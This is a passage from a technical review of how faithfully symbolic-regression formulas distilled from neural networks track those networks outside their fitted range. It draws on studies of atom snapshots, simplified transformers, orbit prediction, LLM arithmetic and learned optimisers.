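Writing out the pieces exactly requires a long formula. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit adds about nine nodes to the formula, so 12 units need 109 nodes and 64 units need 577. The PySR studies described earlier limited formulas to 20 and 25 nodes, enough for two units. The number of pieces also rises steeply with the number of variables. According to Rocha and colleagues, approximating a curved function of d variables to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces. For an error of 0.01, that is about ten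 pieces with one variable and 10,000 with four.

Most of these pieces make little difference inside the range, but a small bend near the edge can change the output much more outside it. Suppose the network that fits x² between −3 and 3 has an extra unit that contributes 0.2max(0, x − 2.5). Inside the range, this unit adds at most 0.1 to the output and about 0.0003 to the mean squared error of a formula that omits it. At x = 10, it adds 1.5 to the output.

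Search methods can also favour familiar forms over the network's actual behaviour. Morales and Sheppard propose the formula's form with a transformer trained on synthetic expressions of at most seven operators, so it cannot propose a function with dozens of straight pieces. In one experiment, the target was a cosine of x², and they distilled the network repeatedly as its training data grew. An early round found the correct form while the network's predictions were still noticeably wrong, though later rounds often lost it. This result would please a scientist looking for the target function, but the formula omits the network's errors, which an audit is meant to find. In other networks, such an error could be a sudden jump in a credit score at a certain income, or a small region where a medical model reverses its advice.

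### Operators that resemble the network

One reply is to give the search the functions that networks use, such as max, absolute value and tanh. This repairs the mismatch in growth. If a network follows x² up to 3 in either direction and the tangent beyond, then with m = min(|x|, 3) its output is exactly

m(2|x| − m).

For |x| up to 3, m equals |x| and the formula gives x². For larger |x|, m is 3 and the formula gives 6|x| − 9. The formula has 14 nodes, compared with three for x × x, but is still fairly easy to read.

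However, adding the operators does not ensure that the search will use them. Between −3 and 3 the two formulas are identical, so PySR would choose the shorter one, x². The auditor would also have to extend the fitted range, for example to −10 to 10, where x² differs from the network's output by up to 49. A formula containing tanh would also need a wider range, because the sigmoid network trained on x² levels off only outside the training range, at more than twice its largest output inside it. Data from the training range alone would not determine the height of either plateau.

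The formula becomes harder to read as it matches the network more closely. With several variables, a formula containing ten max operations can have up to 1,024 cases, depending on which argument is larger in each operation. The auditor can no longer find the direction of an effect by differentiating once, because the slope may differ in sign between cases. At the extreme, the formula is the entire network written out, which matches the network exactly but is no easier to read.

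Published trials give little guidance on whether the exchange is worthwhile. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) describes using PySR with only basic arithmetic operators to distill networks that control simulated systems. When the search also included functions such as tanh, the formulas earned comparable rewards as controllers but were more complex. The rewards measure how well a formula controls the system, so a formula could score well without matching the network. Cybiński and colleagues' main finding was that formulas that matched the network on validation data could extrapolate poorly, and they report that adding division or exponentials to their polynomial operators did not change this. Neither of those operators reproduces a linear tail on its own, so max or absolute value might still have helped.

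## Measured agreement between formulas and networks outside the fitted range

Researchers usually compare distilled formulas with the true values outside the fitted range, because they want formulas that predict well. An auditor instead needs to compare the formula with the network. Cybiński and colleagues made this comparison for two small networks, using artificial inputs that the networks labelled.

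### Artificial snapshots of atoms

The data are snapshots of an 8-by-8 grid of atoms in a quantum simulator. Each snapshot records every atom as spin up (+1) or spin down (−1). The experiment starts with nearly all spins down and ends with partial checkerboard order, and the snapshots come from 28 moments in between.

The TetrisCNN network has several parallel branches. Each branch responds to one small pattern of atoms, such as a single atom or a neighbouring pair, and outputs one number per snapshot. A penalty during training shuts down the branches the task does not need. A small task network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, turns the remaining numbers into the final output. One version classifies snapshots as coming from before or after a change about 1.1 microseconds into the experiment. Another predicts Ω, the strength with which a laser drives the atoms.

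Cybiński and colleagues used PySR to fit formulas to the task network alone. The formula and the network therefore receive the same branch outputs, and any gap between them arises in the task network. The search minimised the mean absolute error, with a penalty on length. It could use addition, negation, multiplication by a constant, and second, third and fourth powers, but could not nest powers. A product of two branch outputs could therefore enter a formula only through a power of their sum.

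For the probes, they chose one paramagnetic configuration (spins in no particular order), one ferromagnetic (spins aligned) and one antiferromagnetic (spins alternating). They made many variants of each by flipping four spins at random. Besides R², they computed the Spearman rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if the formula puts the probes in the same order as the network and −1 if it reverses that order. The table gives the results for Ω, with ρ in brackets.

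| Formula for Ω | Validation R² | Paramagnetic | Ferromagnetic | Antiferromagnetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in one branch | 0.82 | −5.9 (−0.31) | −4.8 (−0.90) | −0.62 (0.72) |
| With a cubic term | 0.91 | −7.1 (−0.31) | −0.04 (0.90) | −0.26 (0.72) |
| With a cubic term and more linear terms | 0.92 | −6.3 (−0.25) | 0.38 (0.87) | 0.12 (0.76) |

An R² of −5.9 means the mean squared gap between formula and network is 6.9 times the variance of the network's outputs on those probes. A constant equal to the network's average output would have been much closer. But the probes in a family differ from their starting configuration in at most four of 64 spins, so the network's outputs may vary little within it, and even a modest gap would then produce a very negative R². Cybiński and colleagues report that the formulas' values mostly stayed within the range found on real data, so an auditor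 who saw only those values would have no reason to doubt them.

The rank correlations, which do not depend on the size of the outputs, are also poor. All three formulas order the paramagnetic probes worse than chance. On the ferromagnetic probes, the straight line nearly reverses the network's order, while the next formula on the Pareto front mostly preserves it. An auditor who used the straight line to learn how flipping spins in an aligned grid affects the network's output would usually get the direction wrong, even though the line's validation R² is 0.82.

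The classifier is simpler because only the single-atom branch remained after training. The task network therefore has one input, z, which depends only on the share of atoms with spin up. The formulas approximate the network's logit, the score that determines the class.

| Formula for the logit | Validation R² | Paramagnetic R² | Ferromagnetic R² | Antiferromagnetic R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.60z | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
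| −z² + 6.35z − 1.22 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| −1.55z² + 5.69z − 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| −0.419z³ − 1.73z² + 6.73z − 0.481 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The formula with the worst validation score, 0.50, did better on the ferromagnetic probes than the two formulas with the best validation scores. Its perfect scores on the paramagnetic and antiferromagnetic probes may be partly due to luck. All four formulas give about −11.2 at z = −1.3, although at z = 1 their values range from 3.0 to 8.6. Paramagnetic and antiferromagnetic configurations both have roughly equal numbers of up and down spins, so they produce similar values of z. If those values are close to −1.3, any of the four formulas would score well on both families.

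Cybiński and colleagues also fitted a polynomial to the classifier's decision boundary alone, ignoring the size of the logit. The polynomial gave the same class as the network on every probe in all three families. However, the boundary in this task is a single threshold on z, which hardly moves within a family because four flips change the average of 64 spins by at most 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fit only had to put the threshold on the correct side of three narrow bands of z values. Agreement on the class is also a much weaker requirement than a high R² on the logit, and several of the logit formulas classified real snapshots about equally well. In a second experiment, where the boundary is a curved surface in three variables, a quadratic fit agreed with the network on 98.3% of held-out snapshots.

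These results come from one Pareto front per task, so they cannot show how often such failures occur.

### Simplified transformers

Other ways of simplifying a network can also match it closely on familiar inputs and poorly elsewhere. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) replaced parts of small transformers with simpler versions and compared these proxies with the original models. An auditor needs to make the same comparison for formulas, although these proxies are not formulas themselves.

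Their first models predict closing brackets in artificial sequences with 20 types of bracket. The training set had 200,000 sequences with brackets nested up to ten deep. The test sets contained arrangements of opening and closing brackets that were absent from training, or deeper nesting. The models have two attention layers. An attention layer compares lists of numbers, called queries and keys, to determine how much each earlier position contributes to a prediction. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

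- They projected the queries and keys onto the few directions that accounted for most of the variation in 1,000 training sequences.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the layer use only the highest-scoring position instead of a weighted mixture of positions.

A proxy that reduced the queries and keys to four dimensions made the same prediction as the original model almost every time on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, it often differed from the original, which was still almost always right. A proxy made by clustering behaved similarly. An auditor relying on either proxy would have reported weaknesses that the original model did not have.

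The third simplification had the opposite fault. It matched the original model on unfamiliar arrangements, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the model, which was right about 75% of the time. An auditor relying on it would have missed some of the model's errors. A simplification can therefore pass one test outside the training range and fail another.

In the second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. That head seems to copy earlier text, which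 requires more detail than the simplified version keeps.

There was no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. Friedman and colleagues suggest that bracket types in real code correlate with other nearby clues, so a model can often do without the precise mechanism. Unfamiliar inputs therefore cause trouble mainly when they require something the simplification removed.

They suggest that the gap arises because a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the sample, while a feature that varies little there can still matter elsewhere. The same explanation fits formulas, since a symbolic regression search drops a variable that hardly varied in the sample. They expect that including unfamiliar inputs in the sample would reduce the gap in some cases, but not where an important feature is only weakly represented. The TetrisCNN results confirm the pattern for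 symbolic regression, though again only for small models.

### Inferring the gap from errors against the truth

Many studies report how far the network and the formula each are from the truth, but not how far they are from each other. As in earlier examples, the gap must be at least the difference between the two errors. It also has an upper limit. If e_f and e_g are the root-mean-square errors of the network and the formula on the same inputs, the root-mean-square gap satisfies

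|e_f − e_g| ≤ gap ≤ e_f + e_g.

If both errors are small, the formula and the network must be close together. If one error is much larger than the other, the gap between the formula and the network must be roughly equal to the larger error.

Tan and colleagues' experiment on the Lorenz equations gives an example of each case. The equations describe a point moving chaotically around two lobes in three dimensions. Tan and colleagues simulated one path of 160,000 steps and used a random linear map to convert its three coordinates into ten, each a different mixture of the original three. Their model has a linear encoder that compresses the ten numbers to three, a block of ReLU units that predicts how fast those three are changing, and a linear decoder that converts the prediction back to ten. They trained it on the first half of the path and tested it on the second.

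The ReLU block was then distilled into three formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. On the second half of the path, the mean squared error was 8.18 with the original block and 15.65 with the formulas. The root-mean-square errors are 2.9 and 4.0, so the root-mean-square difference between the two versions' predictions is between 1.1 and 6.8. That is at most about 7% of the true values' standard deviation of about 93, so the formulas match the network closely on this path, despite having nearly twice its squared error.

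Tan and colleagues also ran both versions on 200 new paths with random starting points, where the formulas' average error was much lower than the network's. The researchers suggest that the ReLU block had overfitted to its single training path and learned piecewise rules that did not carry over to others. The formulas are short polynomials, which cannot reproduce many separate pieces. They are not the exact Lorenz equations, even after a linear change of coordinates, because those equations would stay quadratic and two of the three formulas contain cubic terms.

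The formulas predict Lorenz paths better than the network does, which makes them less faithful surrogates for auditing it. When e_f is far above e_g, the lower limit on the gap is large, so the formulas must have departed from the network on the new paths. An auditor who used them to predict the network's behaviour there would expect small errors and miss the overfitting. Running the network and the formulas from new starting points would reveal the disagreement even without the true equations, but would not show which was wrong.

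### Doubled ranges

The limits on the gap between formula and network are especially tight when the formula is almost exactly true, as in Morales and Sheppard's tests on inputs up to twice the training limits. They gave each network three to five hidden layers of 500 units and trained it on 10,000 points. They repeated the distillation ten times for each of the 13 problems, and all 130 distilled formulas had the correct form.

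They measured every error against the true values. The table converts their mean squared errors for six of the problems into root-mean-square errors and adds the limits on the gap between formula and network.

| True formula | Network's error | Distilled formula's error | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x₀ + x₁x₂) + e^(1.2x₃) | 304.8 | 1.0 | 303.8 to 305.8 |
| 0.15e^(1.5x₀) + 0.5cos(3x₁) | 146.3 | 3.2 | 143.1 to 149.5 |
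| (1 − x₁²)/(sin(2πx₀) + 1.5) | 48.3 | 0.2 | 48.1 to 48.5 |
| x₀ log(x₁⁴) | 15.5 | 0.01 | 15.5 |
| log(2x₁ + 1) − log(4x₀² + 1) | 0.247 | 0.002 | 0.245 to 0.248 |
| x₀⁴/(x₀⁴ + 1) + x₁⁴/(x₁⁴ + 1) | 0.130 | 0.0002 | 0.13 |

The gap is largest for the two targets that grow exponentially, as the mismatch in growth suggests. In the first row, the network is about as inaccurate as a constant equal to the target's average, so the distilled formula can be used to predict almost nothing about the network's outputs there. In the last row, the target stays between 1.997 and 2 throughout the test region, and the network differs from the formula by only 0.13. R² would be enormously negative there, but a gap of that size would not matter for many purposes. An auditor should therefore look at the absolute gap as well as R².

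Part of the gap between the formula and the networks comes from refitting the constants to the original data, which moves the formula towards the true relationship. But this far outside the fitted range, no choice of constants would have made a formula with the correct form match the networks closely.

Morales and Sheppard also fitted formulas directly to the data with six other methods. These formulas show how much extrapolation can vary between runs, although they are not surrogates for the networks. PySR's average error was lower than the network's in nine of the 13 problems. In the logarithm problem in the fifth row, however, its mean squared error averaged 779 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 2,330. Because the errors cannot be negative, a standard deviation three times the mean is possible only if one run accounted for nearly all of the total error. That run must have had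 a mean squared error of about 7,800, on a target that stays between −3.6 and −1.6. The same ratio appears in five of PySR's other results. An auditor who runs the search once could get the bad formula without any warning from its fit inside the range.

### Formulas for every layer

An earlier study by Luo, Lu and colleagues, *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression* (2022), went further outside the fitted range. Their method, SRNet, evolves a formula for each layer of a network and chains the formulas together. They tested it on small sigmoid networks trained on 12 known formulas, and compared it with LIME and MAPLE, which both fit local linear models. Inside the fitted range, they compared all three methods with the network. Outside it, they drew test data from the true formula over a domain five times the size, and plotted the network and the surrogates alongside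 these data.

Inside the fitted range, SRNet's formulas followed most of the networks closely. Outside it, LIME stayed closest to the network, while SRNet tended towards the ground truth, which Luo and colleagues count as better extrapolation. LIME had higher fidelity, but it fits a new linear model around each group of test points, so it is not really extrapolating. Its result mainly shows that a surrogate follows a network more closely where it has been fitted.

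Luo and colleagues propose using an SRNet formula to investigate a network's failed predictions, on the assumption that the formula represents the true relation. One of their own examples shows the risk. The target is 2 sin(x)cos(y), with both variables between −1 and 1, and SRNet's formula for the network is

1.69 sin(x) − 0.01y + 0.0021.

The formula replaces 2cos(y) with a constant almost exactly equal to 1.68, the term's average within the fitted range. At x = 1.5 and y = 2, the formula gives 1.67, but the true value is −0.83. An investigator who assumed the formula was true could mistake a correct network prediction for an error. The formula also can't safely replace the network, because a sigmoid network levels off far outside its training range, while the formula's sine continues to oscillate.

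### Synthetic points in sparse regions

If surrogates follow a network better where they were fitted, adding points outside the main body of the data should help. Ramlan and colleagues tested a version of this idea by adding inputs in sparse regions. Teacher models labelled the extra inputs, and student models learned from the enlarged dataset. The teachers and students were neural networks, random forests, the PySR formula with the best PySR score, and the PySR formula with the lowest training error.

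Four teachers, four students and six datasets gave 96 combinations. The student's error in the sparse test regions fell in 52 of them, and the improvement was statistically significant in 43. Only one pairing of different models helped on every dataset, with PySR's lowest-error formula as the teacher and its best-scoring formula as the student. For that pairing, the improvement ranged from 0.7% to 15% on the five datasets other than Gurson.

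All these errors are measured against the true values, so they do not show whether a formula moved closer to the network that labeled its synthetic points. Those points made up only about a tenth of the enlarged training set. The rest had real target values, so a formula trained this way mostly models the data. An auditor would use the network's outputs as the targets for every point, including the real inputs.

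Ramlan and colleagues observe that formulas that scored well on ordinary test data almost always scored well in the sparse regions too, and they recommend choosing between formulas on that basis. The TetrisCNN results conflict with this, perhaps because the two studies' test inputs differed in how unfamiliar they were. Ramlan and colleagues used the least typical tenth of real datasets, and many of those inputs probably lay within the limits of every variable. Cybiński and colleagues built the TetrisCNN test inputs to be unlike the training snapshots. Error on ordinary data may predict error fairly well just beyond the dense part of a dataset, but poorly further out.

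### The studies compared

| Study | Surrogate | Test inputs | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybiński and colleagues, prediction of Ω | PySR formulas for the task network | Three families of artificial snapshots | Network | R² of 0.82 to 0.92 on validation data, −5.9 to −7.1 on paramagnetic probes |
| Cybiński and colleagues, classifier's logit | PySR formulas for the task network | Same three families | Network | On ferromagnetic probes, R² of 0.56 for a formula with 0.99 on validation data, and 0.84 for one with 0.50 |
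| Cybiński and colleagues, classifier's boundary | Polynomial fitted to the boundary | Same three families | Network | Same class on every probe, with a single threshold to match |
| Friedman and colleagues | Transformers with simplified attention | New bracket arrangements, deeper nesting, new programming languages | Network | Lower agreement on most of the new inputs, none lost on deeper Java code |
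| Tan and colleagues, Lorenz equations | PySR formulas for the ReLU block | 200 new paths | Truth | Formulas much more accurate than the network, so fidelity is low |
| Morales and Sheppard | Distilled formulas with constants fitted to the data | One to two times the training limits | Truth | Formulas more accurate in all 13 problems, with gaps of up to about 305 |
| Luo and colleagues | A chain of formulas, one per layer | Domain five times the size | Truth, with the network plotted alongside | Formulas tend towards the truth, LIME stays closest to the network |
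| Ramlan and colleagues | PySR formulas and other students trained partly on a teacher's labels | Sparsest regions of six datasets | Truth | Error fell in 52 of 96 combinations |

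## What audits with distilled formulas have found

Some researchers have used distilled formulas to draw conclusions about a particular network, as an auditor would. One such study examined a network that predicts the orbits of planets, and researchers have published replies disputing what its formulas mean.

### Force laws from a network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the coordinates of each body at regular intervals. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999.

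The network outputs positions, so the researchers fine-tuned it to output the strength of the force on a planet. The fine-tuning data came from 9,000 systems of one star and one planet, plus two moments from each of 1,000 test systems. From the test systems, they kept the 5,000 moments most similar to the fine-tuning data and drew five random samples of 1,000. For each sample, PySR searched for a formula that gives the network's predicted force from the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. Formulas could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials, and have at most 20 nodes. Newton's law, in which force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², takes ten nodes including its constant.

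| Sample | Formula, up to a constant factor | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | Apart from an oscillating factor, rises with distance and falls with mass |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | Ignores distance, stays between 0.54 and 1 |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | Ignores distance, stays between 0.54 and 1 |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Can be negative, which the strength of a force cannot |
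| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) | Ignores distance, stays between 0.54 and 1 |

To check whether the search was at fault, Vafa and colleagues ran it on an "oracle", a simple nearest-neighbour predictor that receives the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the operators, size limit and sample size were adequate for finding the law when the predictions follow it.

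This control does not show that the five formulas describe the network, because Vafa and colleagues report no error or R² between the formulas and the network's predictions. There is reason to expect a poor match. Three of the formulas vary by less than a factor of two, while the true force in the simulated systems can vary by a factor of about two billion, because planet masses differ by up to 10,000 times, star masses by up to 10 times and orbital distances by up to 140 times. Unless the network's predictions also hardly vary, these three formulas fit them badly.

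The differences between the samples' formulas more likely come from the symbolic regression search than from the transformer, which Vafa and colleagues conclude extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The samples are random draws from one pool, and a single network made all the predictions, so a prediction can't depend on which sample the point ends up in. If no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r fits the predictions, many poor ones will have similar losses, and a new sample or random seed can change which one the search returns. Cox and colleagues saw a milder version of this when five runs on the same simulations produced formulas of very different quality.

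The conclusion that the network predicts forces badly is better supported and does not depend on the formulas. In a separate test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true force vectors and plotted its predictions for the rest. These predictions were visibly wrong, while the oracle's were close to the truth.

The oracle had an advantage in the main experiment. When the star is much heavier than the planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so it can hardly be inferred from the coordinates, but the force is proportional to that mass. The network could infer the mass only from the two labelled moments in each test system, whereas the oracle received it as an input. Vafa and colleagues largely removed this difference in a further experiment by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred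 from the motion. The search on that network's force predictions returned m₁e^(−r), which at least falls with distance but is still far from Newton's law.

They also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five simulated systems and about 2% of the force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions for the missing values were poor. Within each system, the force is a constant divided by r², so a model that recognised the pattern could have worked out all the missing values from just one known value.

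### Two replies about the orbit network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the network's design. The original network divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and has to learn from scratch which bins are close together. They found that, in the released network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from the numbers representing its bin had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit became a scattered cloud of points. A network that represents positions this imprecisely cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone forces.

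They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation, with one planet and a fixed star. When the network could use the last 100 positions, a linear readout recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When the network could use only the last two, the readout recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so a network can evidently predict orbits well by continuing an ellipse, as Kepler did, without computing an accurate force.

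The network with two positions has little choice. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²,

where r(t) is now the planet's position and a its acceleration, so the network must compute the acceleration in some form to predict well. This reply therefore supports the original finding about the original network, but shows that it does not extend to transformers in general.

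Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning instead. When they repeated the orbit experiment with fine-tuning, the network's later layers changed a great deal. The network discarded quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. Three of the five formulas above fit this account, since they contain a mass and no distance. Their own method leaves the network unchanged and trains only a linear readout of its internal values. In tests on unfamiliar systems, these readouts reached correlations above 0.90 with the true quantities, while methods that retrained the network could fall to about 0.05.

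The two replies may be compatible. A correlation of 0.90 means a linear fit explains about 81% of the variation, so an unchanged network could contain only a rough version of the force. Neither reply shows that the network uses the force to predict positions. A researcher could test this by altering the force inside the unchanged network and checking whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

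Internò and colleagues also distilled their readouts into formulas, using simulations of fluids. In a turbulent layer of gas, the true internal energy is 1.5P, where P is the pressure, and PySR returned 1.48P. They interpret this as recovering a physical law from the network. However, in unfamiliar simulations the readout missed the true energy by 37% on average, even for the best of four networks, while the formula misses it by 1.3%. The two therefore differ in those simulations by at least 35% of the true energy on average, so the formula doesn't reproduce most of the readout's error. Pressure is also one of the network's inputs, so the network only has to preserve it for a linear readout to produce 1.5P.

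### Arithmetic in a small language model

Tan and colleagues used PySR to look for the formulas Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct computes in four arithmetic tasks: adding two three-digit numbers, multiplying them, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counting the 1s in a string of six 0s and 1s. They inserted the numbers into a fixed prompt, took the model's most likely reply and extracted the final number with a text-matching rule. They then ran PySR for 5,000 rounds on the inputs and answers. In the first three tasks, PySR found the correct formula but selected a different one. For counting, the correct formula was not on the Pareto front.

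For temperature, the selected formula as printed is

1/((x − 168.86)(x − 129.65)) + x/(x − 51.87) + 33.79.

| Celsius | Correct Fahrenheit | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 33.8 |
| 30 | 86 | 32.4 |
| 52 | 125.6 | 433.8 |
| 100 | 212 | 35.9 |
| 200 | 392 | 35.1 |

The formula has poles at 51.87, 129.65 and 168.86, and away from them it stays between about 30 and 40. The correct formula, 1.8x + 32, was on the same Pareto front with far fewer nodes, so the longer formula must have had a lower error. But if the model mostly answered correctly, as Tan and colleagues believe, a formula that gives about 35 for nearly every temperature would have had a very large error. The most likely explanation is a misprint, perhaps a missing term proportional to x. The alternative is that the model got nearly every conversion wrong. Asking the model to convert 100 degrees would help show which is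 true.

The extra term x/(x − 51.87) looks like a fit to a few wrong answers, because its pole makes it matter mostly at one or two inputs. At whole-number temperatures, it is −59 at 51 degrees and 400 at 52, then shrinks quickly. The term with the other two poles never exceeds 0.2 in size at a whole number.

The multiplication formula, x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)), raises the same suspicion. The sine of a whole number in radians has no obvious connection with the number's decimal digits, so a language model's mistakes are unlikely to follow it. But these sines vary almost like random numbers, so the search can find constants that make the formula spike at a number where the model happened to be wrong.

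A single wrong answer could displace the correct formula. If the model answers 999 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one wrong answer accounts for the correct formula's entire loss. A longer formula that comes a fifth closer to that wrong answer, and barely changes the others, cuts the loss by 36%. The correct formula's loss is then more than 1.5 times the lowest, so PySR's default rule excludes it.

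The addition formula is a better candidate for a systematic error. Read as a sum, it is roughly

x₀ + 1.07x₁ + x₁/(x₀ − 70.16),

with a small correction that lowers the result for large x₁. The pole is outside the three-digit numbers, but the last term still matters near it. With x₁ = 500, it adds about 17 when x₀ is 100 and only 0.6 when x₀ is 900. If this describes the model, its answers should tend to be too high when the first number is close to 100.

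An auditor could use new questions to distinguish between the two explanations. For multiplication, one set could pair first factors where the formula has a spike, such as 132 and 842, with second factors that were not in the fitted sample. A second set of random pairs would show how well the formula predicts answers in general. If the formula predicts the model's answers better than x₀x₁ on both sets, the extra term describes a pattern in the errors. If it does worse, the term probably fitted individual answers.

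The auditor should also read the model's full replies. Many contained explanations as well as a number, and Tan and colleagues limited each reply to 250 tokens, so the extraction rule may sometimes have picked a number from an unfinished calculation. Any resulting error would come from the test rather than the model's arithmetic.

An auditor could run the model on all 64 six-digit binary strings, so the formula is unnecessary for counting. As printed, the formula uses only the first four digits, which would suggest that the model ignores the last two. It also gives −4.8 for 000000 and 5.9 for 001000.

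### Searching for inputs that break a requirement

A formula can help find failures even if nobody reads it. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* presents FalConN, a method that uses formulas to look for inputs that make a system break a requirement. In the test system, a neural network controls the current in a coil to keep a magnet floating above it at a target position, which can change over time. One requirement is that whenever the magnet is off target by more than a small tolerance, it must return within two seconds and stay there for at least a second.

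The method works in a loop:

1. Run the system with a random sequence of targets and record what happens.
2. Train a neural ODE, a network that outputs how fast the system's state is changing, on all the recordings so far.
3. Use symbolic regression to find candidate formulas for the neural ODE's outputs.
4. Simulate the system with each candidate, and keep the one that stays closest to the recordings.
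5. Use an optimiser to find the sequence of targets for which this formula predicts the worst violation.
6. Run the real system with that sequence. If it breaks the requirement, stop. Otherwise, add the new recording to the data and return to step 2.

The formula makes step 5 easier because the optimiser can calculate the formula's slopes exactly. Optimising directly through the neural ODE would avoid the error that distillation adds, but the paper describes this as likely to be much harder and does not try it.

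Step 4 explains why the method selected a formula of complexity 23 over one of complexity 30 that had a lower error in the rate of change. Errors in a rate of change add up over time if they keep the same sign, and largely cancel if they alternate. For a freely moving object, a constant error of 0.01 in acceleration puts the position off by 0.5 after ten seconds. An error of 0.1cos(20t) has a mean square fifty times as large, but never puts the position off by more than 0.0005. A search that minimises the error in acceleration would choose the formula with the constant error, even though it is much worse for simulation. The paper's own reason for comparing trajectories is that longer formulas can overfit the sampled rates of change.

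FalConN found a violation in all ten repetitions for two requirements, after an average of 3.0 and 2.4 runs of the real system. For the third, it found one in six of ten repetitions, after an average of 4.8 runs in those six. The method counts a violation only after step 6, so all these violations occurred on the real system. In one example, the formula predicted a margin of −2.13 and the real margin was −2.01; a negative margin means a violation. The paper also excludes lucky cases, in which the real system violated the requirement although the optimiser had not finished properly.

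Another tool, FReaK, found violations of the third requirement in all ten of its repetitions, although it needed more than 160 runs on average, so FalConN's four failed repetitions do not suggest that the system meets the requirement. When FalConN needed more than one round, it was usually because the optimiser had stopped without a solution, so a failed search may reveal little about the formula or the system. A successful search does not identify the faulty part, since the violation could come from the neural controller or from targets that change too fast for any controller to follow. In the published examples, the targets for two of the requirements jump back and forth rapidly.

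### The rules of learned optimisers

An earlier study depended much more on reading the formula. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, and some researchers train a second network to do this job. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, asked what rule such a network learns. They trained one on small image classifiers and recorded its outputs along with the gradients it received, which are the slopes of the classifier's error with respect to each weight. From the 20 most recent gradients and the step number t, the search produced this formula for the change in a weight:

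−0.013e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) · erf(sinh(g₀) + Σ cᵢ tanh(gᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is the gradient i steps ago, the cᵢ are constants, and erf is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. Zheng and colleagues recognise several techniques from hand-designed optimisers in the formula. The steps shrink to about 1% of their initial size by step 100. The sum works like momentum, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones. The erf terms limit the effect of very large gradients.

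As a control, they ran the search on the outputs of known rules. It recovered plain gradient descent exactly and momentum approximately. For the artificial rule

g₀² + g₁ + 2g₂ + e^(g₄),

it returned

0.997g₀² + 2tanh(0.47g₁ + g₂ − 0.101g₉) + 1.0007 + g₄,

with an R² of 0.98. The true rule contains no tanh. The search could substitute one because tanh z is close to z when z is small, just as e^z is close to 1 + z. For large gradients the substitutes fail: at g₂ = 3, the true term is 6 and the tanh term is about 2. A tanh in a distilled rule is therefore weak evidence that the network limits large gradients. Giving the network a very large gradient and watching whether its output levels off would be a better test.

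For another learned optimiser, Zheng and colleagues report an R² of 0.88 between the formula and the network, so the formula misses 12% of the variation in the network's updates. They also trained a classifier using formulas in place of the networks. For that optimiser, the classifier's final loss was 0.09 with the formula and 0.08 with the network. For a different optimiser, it was 0.33 with the formula and 0.19 with the network. A close match in final loss does not show that the updates agree, since different update rules can reach similar losses.

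### Medical and credit predictions

Tan and colleagues used SLIME, Fong and Motani's method for fitting local formulas, to explain networks, including one that predicts diabetes and another that assesses credit applicants. These were benchmark tests rather than full audits, but they compare the formulas directly with the networks.

The diabetes network uses eight measurements and is right about 70% of the time. Around each of five patients, the formula gave the same class as the network on at least 97% of the weighted neighbourhood. For one patient, the formula for the probability of class 0 is

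c(1/(sin x₅ − 0.71) + x₄ + x₅ + x₁ + 1/(x₆ − 0.12)) − 0.45,

where c is a small positive constant. In the dataset's usual order, x₁ is blood glucose, x₄ insulin, x₅ body mass index and x₆ a score for family history. Class 0 usually means no diabetes, so the formula appears to show that higher glucose makes the network less likely to predict diabetes. This would be an alarming fault in a medical model.

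A labelling mistake is a more likely explanation. The formula for another patient also gives class 0 a higher probability as age and body mass index rise, which is again the reverse of what doctors would expect. If the table's class labels are swapped, both formulas make sense. An auditor could check this by raising the glucose value in one patient's record and running the network again.

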